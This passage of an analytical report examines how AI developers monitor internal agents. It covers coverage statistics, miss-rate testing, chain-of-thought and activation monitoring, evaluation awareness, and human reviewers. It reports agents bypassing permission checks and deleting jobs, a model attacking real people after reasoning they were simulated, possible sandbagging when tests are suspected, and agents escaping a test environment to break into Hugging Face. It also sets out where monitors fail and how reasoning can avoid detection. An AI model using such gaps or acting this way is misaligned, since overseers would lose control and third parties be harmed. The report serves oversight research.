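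OpenAI's March figure may still be correct despite these estimates, because it described coding agents several months earlier and the company may have counted differently. But a reader who knew only that less than 0.1% of coding traffic was unmonitored could easily have assumed the same of OpenAI's agents in general. With coverage of 75% to 94%, and harm spread evenly, the company in the worked example would catch between 5.4 and 6.8 of its ten harmful sessions.

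Anthropic's coverage varies much more. Its August 2026 risk report lists the share of internal traffic that its after-the-fact monitors read, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent programs | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
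| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Instructions and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A single coverage figure would leave out most of this. The monitor in the first row reads all of the traffic, but only the text the model wrote. It would see a command to delete db_old but not whether the employee had asked for the deletion. The monitor that also reads the instructions can judge this better, but it saw about half of the text from agent programs at some point. A company could truthfully describe the same arrangement as full coverage or as 50%.

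Monitoring a small random sample of sessions can reveal harmful actions that agents repeat often, but it will probably miss a single event. If a monitor reads 0.2% of sessions, it has a one in 500 chance of reading the one session in which an agent destroys a backup. If agents exceed their permissions in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is about 86%.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all took place in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. The incidents show that a company should not assume harm is rarer where it monitors least, though they are too few to establish that harm concentrates there.

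In another case from the blog, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started further agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Controls Anthropic has since introduced would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. When the report came out, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

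By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its review of finished sessions to most other internal use of its most capable agents. It also acknowledged a gap in its monitoring of evaluations, the tests in which its models had reached outside systems. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts.

### What a test without misses proves

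Because harmful sessions are so rare in real use, developers measure miss rates on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers create to show an agent doing harm. If a monitor flags all 300 transcripts in a test, its miss rate on cases of this kind could still be about 1%. A monitor that misses 1% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching 300 in a row. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%.

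This means that a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean result at most about one time in 20. The miss rate does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below 1%.

As a rule of thumb, if a monitor misses nothing in testing, the upper limit on its miss rate is three divided by the number of tests. After 30 tests without a miss, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, and supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests. A miss rate of 1% would be excellent in the worked example but much less reassuring for a company whose agents attempted thousands of harmful actions a month, since dozens could get through.

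The calculation works only if the tests are independent. If a tester writes 30 transcripts and makes ten versions of each by changing names and file paths, a monitor that detects one version will probably detect the other nine. The 300 results then carry little more information than 30 would, and the correct limit is closer to 10% than to 1%. The test data for the monitor Naihin and colleagues built in 2023 had this weakness.

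Even 300 independent tests don't measure how a monitor performs on cases unlike the ones tested, and this limitation matters more than the arithmetic. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers made the test cases.

If a developer had happened to test only the kind of case with the 0.2% miss rate, it would have had a 55% chance of seeing no misses in 300 tests. It could then have reported, with correct statistics, that the miss rate was below 1% at 95% confidence, even though the same monitor would have missed almost one in four of the hardest cases. More tests of the easy kind would have made the estimate more precise without revealing the higher miss rate on harder cases.

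A low miss rate in testing therefore needs a separate argument that the test cases resemble what agents would really do, or are at least as hard to detect. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes making this argument convincingly as an open problem. Testing on real cases found by hand, as AISI did with its cheating monitor, doesn't fully solve it, because people find the cases that are easiest to notice.

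A poor test result is easier to act on than a good one. If a monitor misses 23% of a plausible set of attacks, its developer knows of a weakness and can work on it, even if no agent has yet tried such attacks.

### What outsiders can check

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about reviewing their internal agents' actions. It concludes that outsiders cannot tell from this information how effective either company's monitoring is overall. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

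It objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those flags get through the later filters to a person. If a monitor flagged 90% of the attacks and a filter then discarded a third of those flags, only 60% of the attacks would reach a reviewer, but the published figure would still be 90%. The filters have a lot to remove. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's second stage passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers for manual review.

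OpenAI says its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but GovAI argues that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose ten sessions are harmful, four obviously and six subtly. Employees report the four obvious ones, and the monitor flags those and one subtle one. Like OpenAI's monitor, it has matched every human report and found an extra case, but it has missed half of the harmful sessions.

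GovAI makes five recommendations to the companies. Following the first three would provide every term in the formula for the share of harmful actions caught.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it would tell an outsider |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | Coverage |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to human review | (1 − miss rate) × share of true flags that reach a reviewer |
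| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Share that the reviewer escalates |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Detection delay |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a real agent might attempt | Whether the second and third figures apply outside the test |

The fifth requirement is the hardest to satisfy, for the reasons Griffin and colleagues give, and the second and third depend on it. The others mostly involve counting things a company could already count. Anthropic's breakdown by type of traffic meets much of the first.

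The list omits false alarms. An outsider who knew that reviewers escalated 80% of the synthetic attacks would also want to know how many false flags they were reading at the time. Reviewers who do well with 50 transcripts a week might do much worse with 2,000. A company could improve its figures for the second recommendation by lowering the threshold so that reviewers receive more of everything. The effect on their performance might not appear in the figures for the third if the company tested them during a quiet week. The number of flags per reviewer would be easy to add.

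Publishing such figures could also help people avoid the monitor, especially if they show a low sampling rate for a named kind of traffic. AI models could learn the figures too, since they are trained on public text. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its August report to keep them out of search engines and training data, according to the blog ai.rud.is. The blog describes this as reasonable but also as a further loss of transparency. Most of what GovAI asks for is overall shares, which reveal much less than a description of a particular gap, so the argument for keeping them secret is weaker.

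Independent evaluators could see the details without publishing them. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring one at a time. The first claim is that monitors run wherever the company uses AI internally, and the second is that those monitors would detect a rogue deployment. An evaluator can check the first by comparing the company's records of model use with the monitor's records. Checking the second still requires realistic test cases, which access to the company's systems does not provide.

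## What a monitor can see and whether it can be trusted

The same monitor can do well on one agent and badly on another, because some agents leave clearer evidence of what they are doing. Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it when it does something undesirable. This definition is narrower than the one in AISI's primer but easier to measure.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measures monitorability by the "percent uncaught", the share of runs that the monitor fails to catch. This share varied between pairs of agents and monitors. A company can therefore make its agents more monitorable without changing them, by using a better monitor or giving the same monitor more evidence.

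In the disk-space case, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | What a monitor might find |
|---|---|
| Actions | A command that deletes db_old and everything in it |
| Results of actions | A listing in which db_old takes up 40 gigabytes and has not changed for eleven months |
| Reasoning text | The agent calls the folder stale and never mentions backups |
| Internal activity | Possibly a sign that the agent suspects the folder matters, though it did not write this down |

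### Actions and their results

An agent's actions are the evidence a monitor is least likely to lose, because every command passes through the harness. They also take little storage, since a command is short compared with everything the agent reads and writes.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum. It works when the action is obviously incriminating, such as sending the customer database to a stranger. Deleting db_old is more ambiguous, because the command looks the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or knew that the folder was the only backup. Deciding whether to block the command may not require knowing which it was. The company will want to know afterwards, because it should give clearer instructions after a mistake but withdraw the agent everywhere after sabotage.

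The results of actions supply some of the missing context, such as the age of the folder. But they are much longer than the commands, so a monitor needs more compute to read them, and an attacker can plant instructions in them.

Actions also become less informative as the work gets harder to follow. Most engineers can judge whether a delete command is safe, but few could say whether 400 changes to a training program together weaken a safety check.

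The experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking and rolling back suspicious ones, is enough to prevent harm. According to the report, a developer can rely on these safeguards once the model is in use if they are enough, but otherwise needs stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developer intended.

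### Reasoning text

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. To solve a long problem, it usually writes down intermediate steps and reads them back, much as a person does long division on paper. When a task is too hard to do without writing these steps down, a monitor can read them.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's chain of thought gave AI safety a new opportunity, because a monitor could look in it for an intention to misbehave. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, acknowledged that such monitoring would miss some misconduct and recommended using it alongside other methods. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions in building a model would affect it.

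An early study, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning text. Most of the leading reasoning models it tested were "fairly monitorable", and longer reasoning made them more so. AISI later compared the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with its outputs and found that the model was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce misleading outputs. A monitor without the reasoning text could not have made this comparison.

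More informative reasoning takes more computing power. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring monitorability* reports that a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's abilities and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total. The paper also reports that monitoring improves when developers ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning behind its answers. This second method appears to need less extra computing power.

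Outsiders may not be able to read an agent's reasoning. A company that buys access to a model may get only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing. METR ran its tests both with and without the agents' reasoning, and at OpenAI's request it used only OpenAI's models to monitor the GPT-5 transcripts that included reasoning.

Reasoning text can also give a bad reason for an action. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would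 harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

A monitor that accepted the stated reason would have let the attack through. An agent's reasoning text is therefore better evidence against an action than for it. The monitor should block a command if the agent writes that it is about to destroy a backup, but it still has to check the agent's basis for writing that a folder is junk.

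### How the evidence is weakening

*Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, concludes that present methods of oversight depend on conditions that are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen and finds that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. AISI based the report on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, a literature review and its own analysis.

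Some of these changes would follow from a different model design. A "latent reasoning" model would keep its intermediate steps as numbers in its internal state, so there would be no reasoning text to read. Agents that now keep notes and exchange messages in ordinary language could also switch to numerical formats that people cannot read. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over. A developer with no wish to hide anything could adopt it because it worked better.

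The report's probabilities are judgements, and a rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. In a personal note, lead author Jordan Taylor called current oversight "Not great, not terrible". But the report warned that developers may not notice some of the loss, because they do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

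AISI began tracking these properties in its pre-release tests of models. On 2 December 2026 it reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than it had expected. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

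This affects how likely a monitor is to find a plan in the text. If a model needs to write only when a task would take a skilled person more than six minutes, most elaborate misconduct should leave a written trace. If the threshold is 40 minutes, much less of it has to. The comparison is rough, because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas an agent planning to sabotage a server must first take actions to explore it. A model that can work without writing may still write, but Astra does so less than earlier models. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says it did not intend this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to become still harder to monitor.

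Developers have reported the same trend in their own models. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AISI's simulations also suggest that recent models are better than earlier ones at avoiding detection.

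AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is difficult to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. The May report had recommended that developers track and report changes in monitorability, design systems so that oversight remains possible, and invest in fallback techniques. Tracking is probably the easiest to start, since a developer can run the same tests on every new model.

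### Measurements of internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has worked out so far. These might include something the model has not written down, such as that a folder looks like a backup.

The simplest way to use activations is with a probe, like those in the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring. A developer trains the probe on activations from examples of, say, deceptive and honest answers. Probes add little computation, and OpenAI's probes inspect every word or word fragment the model produces, according to *Rogue AI agents*. But a probe detects only what its developer trained it to detect, so probes will miss an agent's doubts about a backup if nobody has built one for them.

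*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that puts activations into words. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

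The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so it could in principle produce wording that helps the second copy rebuild the numbers but misleads a person. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Live monitoring usually leaves no time for such checks. The method also takes a lot of compute compared with a probe, because the part that writes the descriptions is itself a full-sized language model.

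Anthropic nevertheless supports its production monitors with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within about 18 months, partly because it was losing confidence in monitors that read only outputs and reasoning.

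A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move from ambitious explanation to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* cautions more generally that measuring an AI's "thoughts" can have problems as deep as those of observing its behaviour. For this reason, its author no longer accepts the common argument that only internal measurements can be trusted because a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour but not its thoughts.

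Reading a model's activations requires access to its internal computations, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not have. The company can check commands and logs itself, but it depends on the provider for anything internal.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers rely largely on tests to learn how an agent behaves and how well a monitor detects its misconduct. They then assume that the agent will behave similarly in real use. This assumption is weaker if the agent can tell tests from real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might exploit the difference by deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities or by appearing more cooperative than it is.

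AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. If the model behaves the same way in real use, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of misconduct is no higher than about 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and that suspicion alone could have kept it from misbehaving. Then only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and with those alone, the limit rises to about 7%. The limit may need to be higher still, because the model may have had suspicions in those 40 runs that it never wrote down.

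A model may consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it may act the same either way. The appropriate limit therefore lies somewhere between 0.3% and 7%, depending on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no information about this effect.

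The assessment does report how often suspicion of being tested seemed to affect a model's choices. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript of a behavioural audit, and another model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages do not show whether the choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. A developer could investigate this by comparing misconduct rates in runs with and without signs of suspicion, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

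Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes. Bad behaviour in a suspected test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, which may be a performance. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The case of Mythos 5 supports this, because the model reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real. A model that often mistakes real situations for tests may behave badly in them because it believes that nothing is at stake.

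### Who monitors the monitor

monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. This is convenient, but the monitor can then share the agent's weaknesses. If a model has learned in training that folders with "old" in their names are disposable, the agent will propose deleting db_old, and a monitor built from the same model may approve the deletion.

An older or simpler monitor may share fewer motives with the agent, but it may not understand what the agent is doing. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a structural limit of monitoring from outside, because the monitor has to be both trusted and capable enough to supervise the agent. Extra computing time can narrow the gap in capability. In experiments reported in *Monitoring monitorability*, a weak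 monitor caught more when it could reason for longer, and the extra time helped more when it could also read the agent's reasoning text. As agents write less of their reasoning, weak monitors will presumably lose some of this added benefit.

An AI monitor may also give different verdicts on the same evidence. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this kind of inconsistency in agents, and the same formula works for monitors:

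consistency = (2p − 1)²

p is the share of repeated runs with a given result. A monitor that flags the same transcript every time scores 1, one that flags it nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that flags it half the time scores 0. Across the 15 models the researchers tested as agents, recent gains in ability brought only small improvements in reliability. A company that upgrades its monitor should therefore not assume that the new one will be more consistent, but can test this by submitting the same transcripts ten times.

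A fixed rule scores 1 by design. A rule that holds every deletion of more than one gigabyte for approval would always hold the deletion of db_old, however persuasive the agent's explanation. But it would also hold the deletion of 40 gigabytes of packages that anyone can download again, and it would not catch an email that sends a customer list to the wrong address. Rules are predictable but narrow, so they work best for the few actions that a company can name in advance and never wants an agent to take alone.

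Simple checks can also show when an AI monitor has stopped working. A program can count the monitor's verdicts and raise an alarm if the number falls while the agents are still busy. Staff can insert known examples of harmful conduct into the monitor's queue to see whether it flags them, and they can review a sample of the actions it allowed. None of these checks requires a second AI model, which would itself need monitoring. Outside evaluators can repeat them, since a company has an interest in good results.

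### When a second monitor helps

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and a flag from either one stops the agent. If their errors are independent, the second monitor catches 90% of what the first one misses, so the pair misses 1% of harmful actions. If both monitors miss the same actions, the pair still misses 10%.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If both monitors have the miss rate m and the correlation between their errors is r, the share that both miss is:

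m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between errors | Harmful actions missed by both monitors | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

Even a modest correlation between monitors' errors removes much of the benefit of combining them. Monitors that have nothing in common can still make correlated errors, because some harmful actions are hard for any monitor to recognise. Suppose one case in five is hard, and each monitor misses 42% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones, which is 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both monitors miss about 3.6% of all cases, almost all of them hard, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all cases.

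Adding a mediocre monitor with different weaknesses can therefore help more than adding a second good one. If an AI monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, a set of fixed rules misses 60%, and their errors are independent, the two together miss 6%. Adding an exact copy of the AI monitor would leave the figure at 10%. A company can also make errors less alike by using models from different developers, or by giving one monitor the reasoning text and another only the actions. However, if both monitors read the same incomplete log, they will both miss whatever it leaves out.

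The company can measure how alike the errors are by running both monitors on the same 1,000 harmful test transcripts and counting how many both miss. About ten joint misses would suggest that the monitors err independently, and a hundred would mean that one monitor is redundant. As with any miss rate, the result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, the two together flag about 0.2%. For a company with ten million sessions a month, that means about 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Sending an alert only when both monitors flag a session would cut the false alarms to about ten, but the pair would then miss 19% of harmful sessions, because a miss by either monitor would suppress the alert.

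## The people who review alerts and can stop the agent

Some alerts go to a person, however many monitors a company combines. Policymakers and companies often call this person the "human in the loop", but the phrase covers three jobs. An approver decides whether an action may run. A reviewer reads an alert after the action and decides whether it points to real harm. Someone also needs the authority to pause the agent or shut it down.

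At a small company, one administrator may do all three jobs. At a large one, different people will probably do them, and the agent keeps working while they pass information to each other.

### What each job requires

In the disk-space case, the approver is the employee who asked for more space, and she gets the request to delete db_old while she is busy with something else. The reviewer might be a security analyst who reads the transcript an hour later, after the folder is gone. The head of infrastructure, who can stop the agent, doesn't need to read the transcript but does need to know whether the same agent is also cleaning up forty other servers.

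| What the person needs | Approver | Reviewer | Person who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The command and what it would change | The transcript, the monitor's reason and related alerts | What every team has noticed, and what a shutdown would interrupt |
| Time | A minute or so while the agent waits | Long enough to ask colleagues what happened | Availability at any hour |
| Skill | Enough knowledge of the task to foresee the effect | Expertise in the work the agent was doing | Judgement about risk across many agents |
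| Power | To refuse, even if the work is late | To question staff and escalate | To halt runs, revoke access and refuse a restart |

A company that adds an approval button has filled only the first column, often with someone who has little attention to spare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users must pursue their own goal while they grant permissions, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee its consequences.

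Reviewers need to understand the field the agent works in as well as how to sort alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that if a bank's monitor flags an agent's decision about a new client, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with the agent's help. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that an automatic check detected, and in two it made an error that the check missed. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic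 functions.

Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one, so a company can't treat an approver's confidence as evidence that the result is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it takes to repair code. But participants also rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they caught the error, which suggests they looked harder.

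An obvious failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the second rate is very rough. If attention does fade this fast, people who approve agents' actions may miss the risky ones, because nearly all the actions they see are harmless.

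Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but regular feedback seems cheap for a company to try.

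The participants were looking for faulty code in a laboratory, so professional reviewers of dangerous commands might do better. But the paid testers in Anthropic's study of auto mode judged dangerous commands and did worse, catching 13.6%.

Better displays have so far helped less than one might hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first study, the person and the agent together got the task wrong in 16 of the 31 completed attempts. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

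The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. With 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test any new review screen for accuracy as well as speed.

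People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A person, like an AI monitor that reads an agent's explanation, can mistake a sensible-sounding account for evidence. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, people are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A review screen could therefore show the command and its context first, and reveal the monitor's verdict only after the reviewer has given their own.

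### Reviewers who see too many alerts

People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most of those requests were presumably harmless.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue could do to a system that sends risky actions to a person. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews:

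reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Suppose a day's work includes ten dangerous actions. A selective monitor sends the reviewer 50 flags, which include nine of the ten. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the flags, she catches about 7.8 of them. A more sensitive monitor sends 100 flags, which include all ten, but she catches only about 5.6. About 4.4 dangerous actions then get through, compared with 2.2 under the selective monitor.

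Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer could do 25 reviews before tiring (C = 25), the system was safest if it sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, which let 42% of the dangerous actions through. When it sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer could do 50 reviews before tiring, the safest share to send rose to 72%.

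Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed formula. No human reviewers took part, and the simulated reviewer never recovers, as a real one could by taking a break. The simulation is still a reason to measure how reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift, since a company that knew this could decide how many alerts to give each person.

Most of the evidence from people who handle alerts for a living comes from computer security. Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The burnout figure doesn't show how many real attacks the analysts miss.

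Fewer alerts would not solve the whole problem. Dissanayake's participants did at most six tasks and still missed most of the hidden errors, so people can overlook mistakes without being worn out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that researchers have focused on what overseers think and what their tools show, and neglected the design of the job. Automation can make overseers less aware of what is happening and erode their skills. A company could counter this by keeping shifts short and letting reviewers do some of the underlying work themselves.

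### Why detection may change nothing

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research organisation Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that adding a person to the process is not enough for oversight. They say the person must know what the system can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control how it works, and intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, but developers tend to provide pause buttons and confirmation prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

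Their main evidence is fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer was within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

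Reading the steps is often impractical, though. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user with access to all the messages might still not have known which step to question.

Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. These users take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. An employee would be in this position if they approved the deletion of db_old on a screen that showed only the command. The report recommends that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or order it to repeat the work, and give those people time and training.

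The fieldwork covers only one laboratory, so it can't show how common these failures are. The scientists there mostly examined agents' work after it was finished, so the fieldwork is weaker evidence about live monitoring. But the argument that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it doesn't depend on the fieldwork.

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) extends the argument from users to whole companies. Different teams see different parts of a failure. A researcher notices odd behaviour in a transcript, a security tool detects suspicious network traffic, and an engineer deals with a crashed service. Each team can respond sensibly to its own part while nobody judges whether the work as a whole should continue. Singh wants a safety team to assess all the findings before work resumes and to have the power to withhold approval.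 Singh also wants the company to record its reasons for any restart.

### Leaving the reading to monitors

People wouldn't need to read 7,230 words if a monitor read them first and passed on only the serious cases. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents already worked roughly this way in March 2026, when it produced about seven moderate alerts a day. Srikumar and Nguyen expect AI to be more effective than people at flagging problems on a large scale.

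A monitor can also make its findings easier to check by pointing to the evidence for them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can do this for important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as an assumption about an incomplete request. The test also covers whether monitors can identify those choices in the first place. In the disk-space case, a good monitor would report that the agent had assumed db_old was out of date and show the employee the line where it made that assumption, so she could verify the report in a minute.

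If monitors become good at this, they will address much of Passi and Singh's complaint about observation. They would not address Singh's complaint about authority, because a well-supported alert can still go to someone who cannot stop the agent or decides not to.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Both arguments can be tested against an incident in the summer of 2026. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents escaped their isolated environment, shared information through an improvised message board, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the tests.

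The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
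| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and blocked the known weakness, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion from an unknown source | It cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
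| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

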